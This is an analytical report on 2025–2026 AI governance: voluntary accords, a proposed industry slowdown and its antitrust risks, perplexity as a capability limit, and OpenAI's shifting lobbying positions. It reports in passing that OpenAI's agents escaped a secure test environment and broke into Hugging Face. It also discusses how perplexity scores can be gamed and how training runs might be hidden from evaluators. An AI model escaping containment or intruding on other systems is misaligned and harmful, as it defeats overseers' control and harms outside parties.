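| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check progress |

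The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask whether a company hired an auditor by December 31. Most of the substance is still up to the companies, though. They set their own minimum standards and only "aim" to hold the board review. The auditors also have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire one in December and receive no findings for years without missing a date.

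The commitments remain voluntary, but they may have more force than they did in September. Officials have a reason to follow up because the White House announced the dates itself, and a missed deadline would embarrass the administration as well as the company.

### Why Meta refused one text and wrote the other

The same motive could explain Meta's choices in both 2025 and 2026. When it refused the EU code, the AI Act was already law, so a pledge could no longer prevent or weaken it. In September 2026, a pledge could still prevent or weaken legislation in the United States. A company that wants as little binding regulation as possible has good reason to write a pledge while it can still have that effect and to refuse one once the law has passed. Meta fits that description, since it had opposed California's SB 1047 and lobbied for federal preemption.

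The timing supports this explanation. The idea came out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House five weeks before the midterms, and AI executives were bracing for a Democratic Congress, as Gold wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026). But the signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which points the other way. A company determined to avoid legislation might have left that line out, though it may have been needed to get Anthropic to sign, or been an easy way to look reasonable to Congress. In any case, a law requiring only these four steps would be much milder than the state bills that companies were fighting.

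A desire to forestall legislation doesn't explain why the signatories agreed to the accord as a group. OpenAI and Google also had reason to want a milder law, but Anthropic was spending money to get a stricter one. Anthropic could sign because the accord didn't prevent that spending.

Meta could consistently object to "legal uncertainties" in the EU code and still draft a vaguer accord, because vague wording is dangerous mainly when somebody else interprets it and can impose a fine. If Meta promised the Commission to manage risks adequately, and officials later decided that its methods weren't adequate, it could owe billions of dollars. Under the accord, it can promise "robust internal controls" and decide for itself what counts as robust.

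The accord is vague and weakly enforced, so it does little to reassure companies that fear acting alone. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to its own board. The regular meetings might let companies exchange information, but nothing requires them to share what the auditors find. Assurance about one another may therefore not have been the signatories' main aim.

Cost only partly explains which companies signed which text. The accord is cheap for companies that already test their models, and they would have had to pay for some of what it requires anyway, because Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. The code requires more detailed work and also covers copyright. This difference in cost could explain why Meta and xAI preferred the accord. But Microsoft and Amazon signed the more expensive code and not the accord, although both could easily afford an auditor. Their choice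 is also hard to explain if the accord was easier to sign because it is vaguer or has no legal consequences.

A better commercial explanation of who signed the code is that signers had business customers to reassure. Part of the documentation the code calls for is meant for companies that build products on a model, and a signature helps reassure them that their supplier complies with the Act. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and Cohere all sell AI to businesses on a large scale. Meta gives its Llama models away, so it had fewer customers to reassure. This would explain why Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, but not why they were absent from the accord.

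Authorship could explain why Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but not the code. According to reports on the accord's drafting, those two companies did the most to shape it. People are usually more willing to sign what they have written, and they can leave out whatever they dislike. But Meta's preferences may explain both how it shaped the accord and why it signed. Zuckerberg is unlikely to have proposed a copyright chapter or a fine of 3 percent of revenue. AI companies also took part in the consultations on the code, so it wasn't imposed on Meta without a hearing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the accord even though they apparently did little to shape it.

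Pressure from the US government is harder to dismiss. It had accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, so Meta could refuse without annoying its own government. Refusing to sign the White House accord was riskier because the president had signed it himself. The companies wanted his support for data centers, which many communities were resisting, and Anthropic had lost its appeal over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation only four days earlier. The Commission also applied pressure: in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it gave companies two weeks' notice that it would publish the signatories' names.

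Deference to Washington would explain both of Meta's choices but doesn't fit those of several other companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the European code despite the administration's criticism, and Microsoft and Amazon then declined to sign the president's accord.

The best explanation of Meta's behavior is therefore that it cares who enforces its promise and wants to keep Congress from writing a stricter one. The new Congress could help separate these motives by proposing a law that copied the accord's four steps and left each company to judge its own controls. A company that cared mainly about interpreting its own promises could support that law, but one that wanted to avoid legislation altogether would still object.

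## Can rivals agree to slow down? The September 2026 call and antitrust law

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking frontier developers to improve their models more slowly. By that evening, the heads of three competitors had publicly agreed with him. If companies race mainly because they fear slowing down alone, this public support should have changed their behavior. But an agreement among competitors to slow down may break US antitrust law.

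### What the four leaders endorsed

Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the simple models of that time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

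The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices, inspect its training processes and report incidents. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

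Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk said "Dario is right" and that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed publicly the same day, according to Huamani's Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

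None of this settled how much slower the companies would go, when they would start or how anyone would measure it. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would "still seem fast". If a developer planned to release a model every six weeks and instead releases one every eight, it has slowed by a quarter, but outsiders who never saw the plan can't tell.

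The companies may also have wanted different things from the government. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national testing law that could block unsafe models, along with limits on chip sales to China. Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", which could mean anything from mandatory approval to a published checklist.

### Who stayed out

Meta and Nvidia did not join the call. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers trained models more slowly, while Meta could use the time to catch up. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI were not part of it either. Amodei left dealing with China to governments in his third step and argued that a coordinated slowdown could preserve America's lead.

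The call did not persuade the White House adviser David Sacks or President Trump. Trump described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the companies wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Other critics thought Anthropic had an obvious commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead does gain if everyone stops where they are, which makes it odd that three of Anthropic's rivals agreed. They may have been worried enough to accept staying behind, or expected a slowdown to slow Anthropic more than it slowed them. They may also have expected no binding limit at all.

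### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court first asks whether separate companies made an agreement. A company that slows down by itself doesn't violate Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Similar behavior among rivals isn't enough to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement.

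The court then asks whether the agreement is unreasonable. Judges condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without studying their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits to it. An agreement to slow AI development doesn't limit how many subscriptions a company can sell, but customers get a worse product for their money than they otherwise would.

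Officials have treated agreements between rivals on the pace of innovation as illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The AI companies say they want to delay a technology that endangers the public, whereas the carmakers delayed one that protected it. The AI companies' lawyers would certainly stress this difference, but it might not be enough to make an agreement legal.

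*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the precedent that should worry AI companies most. The society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies would do better to argue that common safety tests improve their products, since business customers don't want agents that attack other people's computers. A court can weigh that argument because it claims a benefit to competition.

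Companies have much more freedom when they ask the government for something together. The Noerr–Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects them. In the first, from 1961, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid joint efforts to influence legislation, even by companies that want to harm a competitor. In 1965 it applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow all four of them down.

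Antitrust law may bar AI companies from slowing down together, even if their aim is to get Congress to act. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers wanted a new law, but the boycott they used to get it was a restraint of trade. Private safety standards can also create antitrust risk. Makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many states routinely turned that code into law, yet in 1988 the Court held that the steel companies weren't protected by the doctrine that shields petitioning the government from antitrust liability.

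These cases suggest roughly how courts would treat different kinds of cooperation on AI:

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Jointly ask Congress to limit all developers | Very low |
| Each slow down independently | Very low |
| Share research on dangerous behavior in models | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Write a common safety test | Moderate, and higher if it shuts out competitors |
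| Agree on a maximum capability or a release date | High |

The agreements that would most help companies afraid of acting alone are among the riskiest under antitrust law. A pledge that takes effect only once every major competitor has signed would reassure them most, but it is also an unusually clear agreement among competitors.

### The lawsuit

On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, making subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini less valuable. They are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

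The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked documents or secret witnesses, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that his rivals accepted it in their replies. They don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they don't object to the companies' lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

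But the plaintiffs do use the request for an exemption as evidence. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead anyway. The Supreme Court said in the 1965 case that judges may admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct, so this argument isn't hopeless. If it succeeds, companies will learn not to ask in public whether their cooperation is legal.

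The potential damages are large. If the four companies together have 50 million American subscribers paying $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the subscriptions 5 percent less valuable for a year, each subscriber loses $12. The total loss is $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. Each company that conspires is liable for the full amount, but one that clearly withdraws limits its liability for what the others do later. Antitrust law makes joining an agreement more expensive and gives members a reason to leave.

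The plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed to do something, and it is hard to find a commitment in "Dario is right". Lehane's statement helps them more, because it means three of the companies were talking before the essay appeared. The companies probably did nothing wrong if they discussed how to test models for dangerous behavior, but talks about when to release models would give the plaintiffs a much better case.

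The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers were harmed. Anthropic and OpenAI both had better models on sale by November, which will make this harder. But to reassure one another, the companies need good evidence that each has slowed down, and the same evidence would help the plaintiffs.

Federal courts often take more than eleven weeks to decide whether a case like this can go forward. Until a court rules on the merits, companies have to guess how much cooperation is legal.

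### Amodei's waiver

Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". Both could be right, since existing law allows companies to share safety research and admit evaluators, while agreeing to limit capabilities is legally much riskier. Miller also argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

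It is unclear who could grant what Amodei asked for. The Justice Department can write a "business review letter" stating whether it plans to challenge an arrangement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue an advisory opinion. These would reassure companies about the government but would not stop subscribers from suing. Congress could pass an exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one for such powerful companies.

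Two existing laws come closer to protecting a slowdown agreement. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for companies that register a joint research project, which could cover joint work on safety. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a slowdown would. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. An administration could try to use it for AI safety.

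The Trump administration has been skeptical. On September 15, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which seems to go well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

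Ferguson worried that new rules would keep small companies out while an exemption let large ones stop competing. This objection is reasonable for expensive safety requirements, but it applies less to a limit on capabilities, which restricts the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. The leaders could still use their meetings to discuss prices or customers, and an exemption would make that harder to punish.

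In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies could legally trade competition for safety. A third thought the debate was irrelevant because developers had shown that they needed regulation.

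The legal risk is real, but it is also a convenient excuse. Antitrust law has never stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from slowing down alone.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI has provided the clearest examples of restraint. In August it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI had paused training for a second time after some of its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment on the weekend following the slowdown call.

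Neither decision shows that the call worked. The first came a month before the call, and the second followed an incident in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the company had plenty of reasons to pause, including lawsuits and a Senate investigation. But the pauses show that a frontier developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, at least when the danger is specific and the company would get the blame.

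On September 29, all four companies whose leaders had endorsed a slower pace signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. New models kept coming:

- Google DeepMind reported in October that its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend on its internal measure of capabilities.
- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is generally available, while organizations must apply for Mythos.
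- OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market by November, about three months after saying it would slow Astra's development.

These releases don't break the September promise, since nobody promised to stop releasing models. The companies had probably done much of the work on them before the call. Each company may also have spent longer on safety than it otherwise would have. Still, an outsider would have trouble finding signs of a slowdown. In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI's growing role in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Amodei had given the same development as his first reason for slowing down.

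### Limits on capability

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal, under which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and change those limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

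They needed a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss on a word is 1 bit if it gave the correct word a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and 3 bits if it gave 1/8. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss.

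Suppose a model gives the four words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. These correspond to 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 bits, or 2 per word, so the model's perplexity is 2² = 4. This means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, and better models have lower perplexity.

The measure takes little time to compute, doesn't depend on a human judge, and keeps improving as models grow, whereas models quickly reach the top score on most tests. Developers already use it.

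On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models this way.

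Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models predicted text better than humans did, so a limit near human performance would have stopped the industry years ago. Developers would need to agree which lower scores correspond to dangerous abilities, and they would probably have to revise those scores with each new training method.

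### Could rivals check it?

A company's published score would not be enough, because the company would want its model to look worse than it is. It could flatten the model's predictions so that the correct word gets a probability of 50 percent instead of 90. The model's perplexity on that word would rise from about 1.1 to 2, but it would still pick the same word and be just as useful.

Honest companies could also get different numbers for the same ability. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and each developer divides text in its own way. Suppose two models each need 600 bits to predict the same 1,000 characters. If one splits them into 250 tokens, it uses 2.4 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 5.3, while a model that splits them into 200 tokens uses 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 8. Counting bits per character solves this, since both models score 0.6. The companies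 would also have to use the same text, and it would have to be new to every model, because a model predicts a passage much better if the passage was in its training data.

An independent evaluator could do most of this by keeping the test text secret, running every model itself and checking that nobody had altered the predictions. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September would be well placed to do this. They would find it harder to make sure that a company had shown them its best model. Comparing the company's computing records with the models it declared would help, but a developer could hide a training run among many experiments or rent computers elsewhere.

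Using one evaluator for all the companies would also reduce the legal risk, because competitors wouldn't have to show each other their models. Some risk would remain, since the companies would still be agreeing on a limit. The subscribers could easily use Kaplan's public offer to collaborate as evidence in their lawsuit.

Even if Kaplan's figures are accurate, they may lead companies to take more risks, as happens in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues when companies know exactly how they compare. An evaluator could avoid this by telling each company's rivals only whether it was above or below the limit.

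### What the episode says about motives

The view that companies want restraint but won't act alone best explains the form of the September call. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, but made the harder step, slowing down, conditional on others agreeing to it. Altman matched the promise about evaluators within hours. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started arguing about how to measure progress, which companies would need to settle if their main problem were trust.

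But companies that didn't intend to slow down could also have done all of this. Endorsing the essay required no sacrifice, and a debate about measurement can go on for years while everyone keeps training. The companies also had reason to look responsible before the midterms, because Congress was angry about AI. Their releases in October and November are consistent with every explanation, because under each one companies keep going until someone sets a limit and checks compliance.

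OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain on the commercial view, because they delayed its main product while its competitors carried on. The commercial explanation would be that OpenAI wanted to avoid another expensive accident, and that may be mostly right. Kaplan's objections are easier to explain on this view, since a company that expected to lose under OpenAI's measure would attack it, though so would a company that sincerely thought it was bad.

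Three months is too short to tell these explanations apart. The models released this fall provide little evidence about the September call, and the companies have not agreed on a limit that any of them could break. Better evidence could come in 2027, if OpenAI and Anthropic agree on a measurable limit and one of them reaches it before its safeguards are ready.

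## Why do companies reverse their positions?

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release such models would be "disastrous". By September 2026, OpenAI wanted mandatory federal safety rules. These changes may be smaller than they look, because a company can appear to reverse its position while wanting roughly the same thing throughout. If they are real reversals, OpenAI might also abandon a safety pledge the next time the political mood in Washington changes.

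### Four kinds of reversal

Suppose a company opposes a California bill that would require yearly outside audits, and a year later it says it supports audits. Four different things may have happened:

- Change of principle: the company would now accept the original bill.
- Change of venue: it accepts the same audits, but wants Congress rather than California to require them.
- Support won by amendment: California weakened the audits, and the company supports the new text.
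- Change of words: the company praises audits in public, while its lobbyists, donations and trade associations keep working against them.

A reversal should last longest when the company has come to accept the duty itself. A company that has only changed its mind about which government should set the rules may switch back when another government looks friendlier. One that supports a bill because it was amended can withdraw that support when the bill is amended again. If only the company's wording has changed, there is no reason to expect it to behave differently. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of reversal they are seeing, because they hear the announcement long before they learn what the company's lobbyists did.

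### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's position in 2023 was more complicated than Altman's testimony suggested. In June of that year, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. This was compatible with Altman's call for licenses, which covered only models above some level of ability, but it meant OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future models while resisting rules on the ones it sold.

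On March 13, 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a "voluntary partnership" and for relief from "overly burdensome state laws", Fortune (2025) reported. Companies would get government contracts and warnings about security threats, and the government would get to test their models, according to Meyer. OpenAI had changed its position in principle, from supporting a mandatory license to supporting a partnership that companies could decline. Altman made the change explicit in his testimony in May.

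OpenAI's plan for federal preemption depended on Congress. The National Law Review pointed out that the company had acknowledged this in a footnote, telling the White House that preemption would "require an act of Congress". Congress then declined to pass it, and by May 2026 OpenAI was trying to get large states to pass matching laws. Politico called this a "backup strategy" in an interview with OpenAI's Chris Lehane, which the advocacy group Encode reposted. Lehane said the aim was still a single national standard, so OpenAI had mainly changed which legislatures it was asking to act.

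OpenAI changed the substance of its position that spring, as well as the venue. It dropped its support for the Illinois liability shield and backed yearly audits there instead. On June 2 it published a blueprint for a federal law based on what California, New York and Illinois had passed or were about to pass, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In July, Lehane said a federal law should require independent audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protections, among other things. OpenAI had accepted mandatory rules again, though Lehane also warned states not to attempt "highly technical reviews" that he said were better left to federal experts.

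The strongest candidate for a lasting change of principle is OpenAI's reversal on SB 53, the California law it had lobbied against a year earlier. On August 21, OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. A month before, its own models had broken into Hugging Face. California's disclosure rules did not cover that incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so OpenAI was asking for a rule that would have covered its own failure.

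OpenAI said its new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so its request partly endorsed what it already did, as Anthropic's support for SB 53 had a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the chief executive of an AI control company who thought the request could create a "moat" against smaller developers. That argument is less convincing for startups, which are exempt from the law's main duties. But in the same week that it supported a duty it was already performing, OpenAI asked Massachusetts not to require frequent independent evaluations of its models, which would have given outsiders more power.

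*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on September 9, called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four California bills. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could influence only the governor. One of them regulates companies that make synthetic genes, so it places no burden on OpenAI. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it.

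The request for federal rules also carried little immediate risk. A few days later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

| Date | OpenAI's step | Kind of reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Asks for a voluntary framework instead of licensing | Principle |
| December 2025 | Accepts New York's RAISE Act after the state adopts California's terms | Support won by amendment |
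| By May 2026 | Seeks matching state laws instead of waiting for Congress | Venue |
| Spring 2026 | Drops the Illinois liability shield and backs audits | Principle, on audits |
| June 2026 | Proposes mandatory federal rules | Principle, partly back toward 2023 |
| August 2026 | Asks California to toughen SB 53 | Principle, on duties it already performs |
| September 2026 | Endorses four bills that have already passed | Mostly words so far |

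In early September, OpenAI backed its new strategy by hiring three people to work on state policy, including a former head of Amazon's public policy work in New York, according to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026). Lobbyists can weaken bills as easily as they can help pass them, so the hires mainly confirm the company's shift toward state policy.

### The super PAC that OpenAI's president funded

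While OpenAI courted the states, the super PAC Leading the Future was still spending money from Greg Brockman and his wife. In 2025, the group and its affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. OpenAI wrote on June 1, 2026, that the couple had donated in a personal capacity and that the company did not direct the group.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found a less clear separation between the company and the network. Lehane had advised on setting up the network. The director of Build American AI told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding the project and that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had ever given money. The director may have said "OpenAI" and meant Brockman, but that would mean someone inside the network saw little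 difference between the two.

Brockman's own reversal was quieter, since he changed his lobbying without changing his public statements. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million, and it told the New York Times in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that the group had become "so much of a distraction" and that the couple had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only on September 30, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

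Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor, Alex Bores, and Build American AI endorsed the Illinois audit law after the legislature passed it. But their network kept funding candidates who opposed strict rules, according to Transformer. Its two major donors now wanted different things, since Andreessen Horowitz still disliked state laws. Friendlier statements about regulation were an easy way to keep both donors.

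Stan (2026) argued in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's positions are consistent if it wants to write the rules itself. That fits the footnote, the state strategy and the blueprint. It doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up the liability shield, which was about as favorable a rule as it could have written. Staff had complained about that bill and about the super PAC, and Transformer's account suggests they had some influence.

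### Vetting without a law

Executives at other AI companies changed their minds in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos turned out to be very good at hacking. Many had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone, and in January 2025 he revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results.

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to set up voluntary testing. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners, and work with officials to choose who got it early. Lobbying had reportedly shortened this access period from 90 days in an earlier draft, according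 to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

The administration didn't wait for its own framework:

- June 12: The Commerce Department barred all non-US nationals, including foreign employees of US companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted.
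- June 25: News broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
- June 26: OpenAI released the model to a small group of customers. It sent officials the names and they gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, described. Some US companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back.
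- June 30: The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.
- July 9: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely. A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier developers told Politico the White House's policy was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents several AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process". But companies were afraid to press the White House in case it imposed export controls on them too, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). This fear makes their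 public praise hard to interpret. OpenAI had said it did not want the vetting to become the "long-term default", but in July Altman called it "a very productive process".

The vetting changed what companies could expect if Congress passed nothing. Suppose a law would require a one-week review before each major release, and each week of delay costs a company $50 million. If officials don't otherwise delay releases, the company loses nothing without the law and $50 million with it, so it opposes the law. Now suppose officials start holding up releases without warning, and there is a 50 percent chance of a three-week hold, about as long as Fable 5 was offline. The company then expects to lose $75 million without the law, so it supports the law, even though it likes reviews no more than before. With these numbers, it switches once the chance of a hold passes one in three.

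The law helps only if it replaces the improvised vetting. If the Commerce Department could still stop a release after the company had passed its review, the company would expect to lose $125 million. This may be why Anthropic asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" when it lost its models (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and why OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process". The expected loss also depends on whether officials and companies have agreed on standards. A source told Axios (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*) that officials might never have imposed export controls if the two sides had agreed on how serious a safeguard failure had to be to justify them.

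For executives who had backed deregulation, then, the reversal was mostly a move from unwritten White House decisions to written rules. They could go back to backing deregulation if the vetting stopped. In October, founders and investors in San Francisco were delighted with Trump's renewed promise to let the industry police itself, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). But most startups don't train models that officials would want to vet, so their reaction doesn't show that frontier developers had stopped wanting settled rules.

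### The Global Climate Coalition

American companies and trade groups formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight mandatory cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It cast doubt on climate science and campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries. Its best-known members then left one after another.

| Company | Left | What came before |
| --- | --- | --- |
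| BP | 1996 or 1997 (accounts differ) | The UN climate panel finds a human influence on climate (December 1995); the US government backs binding targets (July 1996) |
| DuPont | 1997 | Negotiations over Kyoto |
| Shell | April 1998 | Governments adopt Kyoto (December 1997) |
| Ford | December 1999 | William Clay Ford Jr., who had environmentalist sympathies, becomes chairman (January 1999) |
| DaimlerChrysler | January 2000 | Ford's exit |
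| Texaco | February 2000 | The exits of BP, Shell and two carmakers |
| General Motors | March 2000 | The exits of its two main American rivals |

The coalition then limited its membership to trade associations, and it shut down in early 2002. By then President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and the coalition said it had "served its purpose".

European law explains the order in which companies left the coalition better than new evidence or the threat of a US law does. BP and Shell had their headquarters in countries that were preparing to cut emissions, and the German company Daimler had just bought Chrysler. New evidence can't explain the order by itself, because companies with the same evidence left up to four years apart, and Exxon stayed until the reorganization. In 1995 the coalition's own scientific advisers had written in an internal paper that the basic science of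 the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". The threat of a US law can't explain the order either, since the Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty like Kyoto that spared developing countries.

The American carmakers seem to have responded to each other's decisions. All three left within about four months, during which neither the science nor the law changed much. Once Ford had left, the carmakers that stayed had to answer questions about why a rival had quit.

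Researchers have studied the oil companies most closely. *Strategic Responses to Global Climate Change* (Levy and Kolk, 2002) compared BP, Shell, Exxon and Texaco and found that the companies' home countries shaped their first reactions, but that their strategies later converged. *Making Sense of Corporate Environmentalism* (Pulver, 2007) argued that economic differences could not explain the split between BP and Shell on one side and Exxon on the other. It attributed the split to their managers moving in different scientific and political circles.

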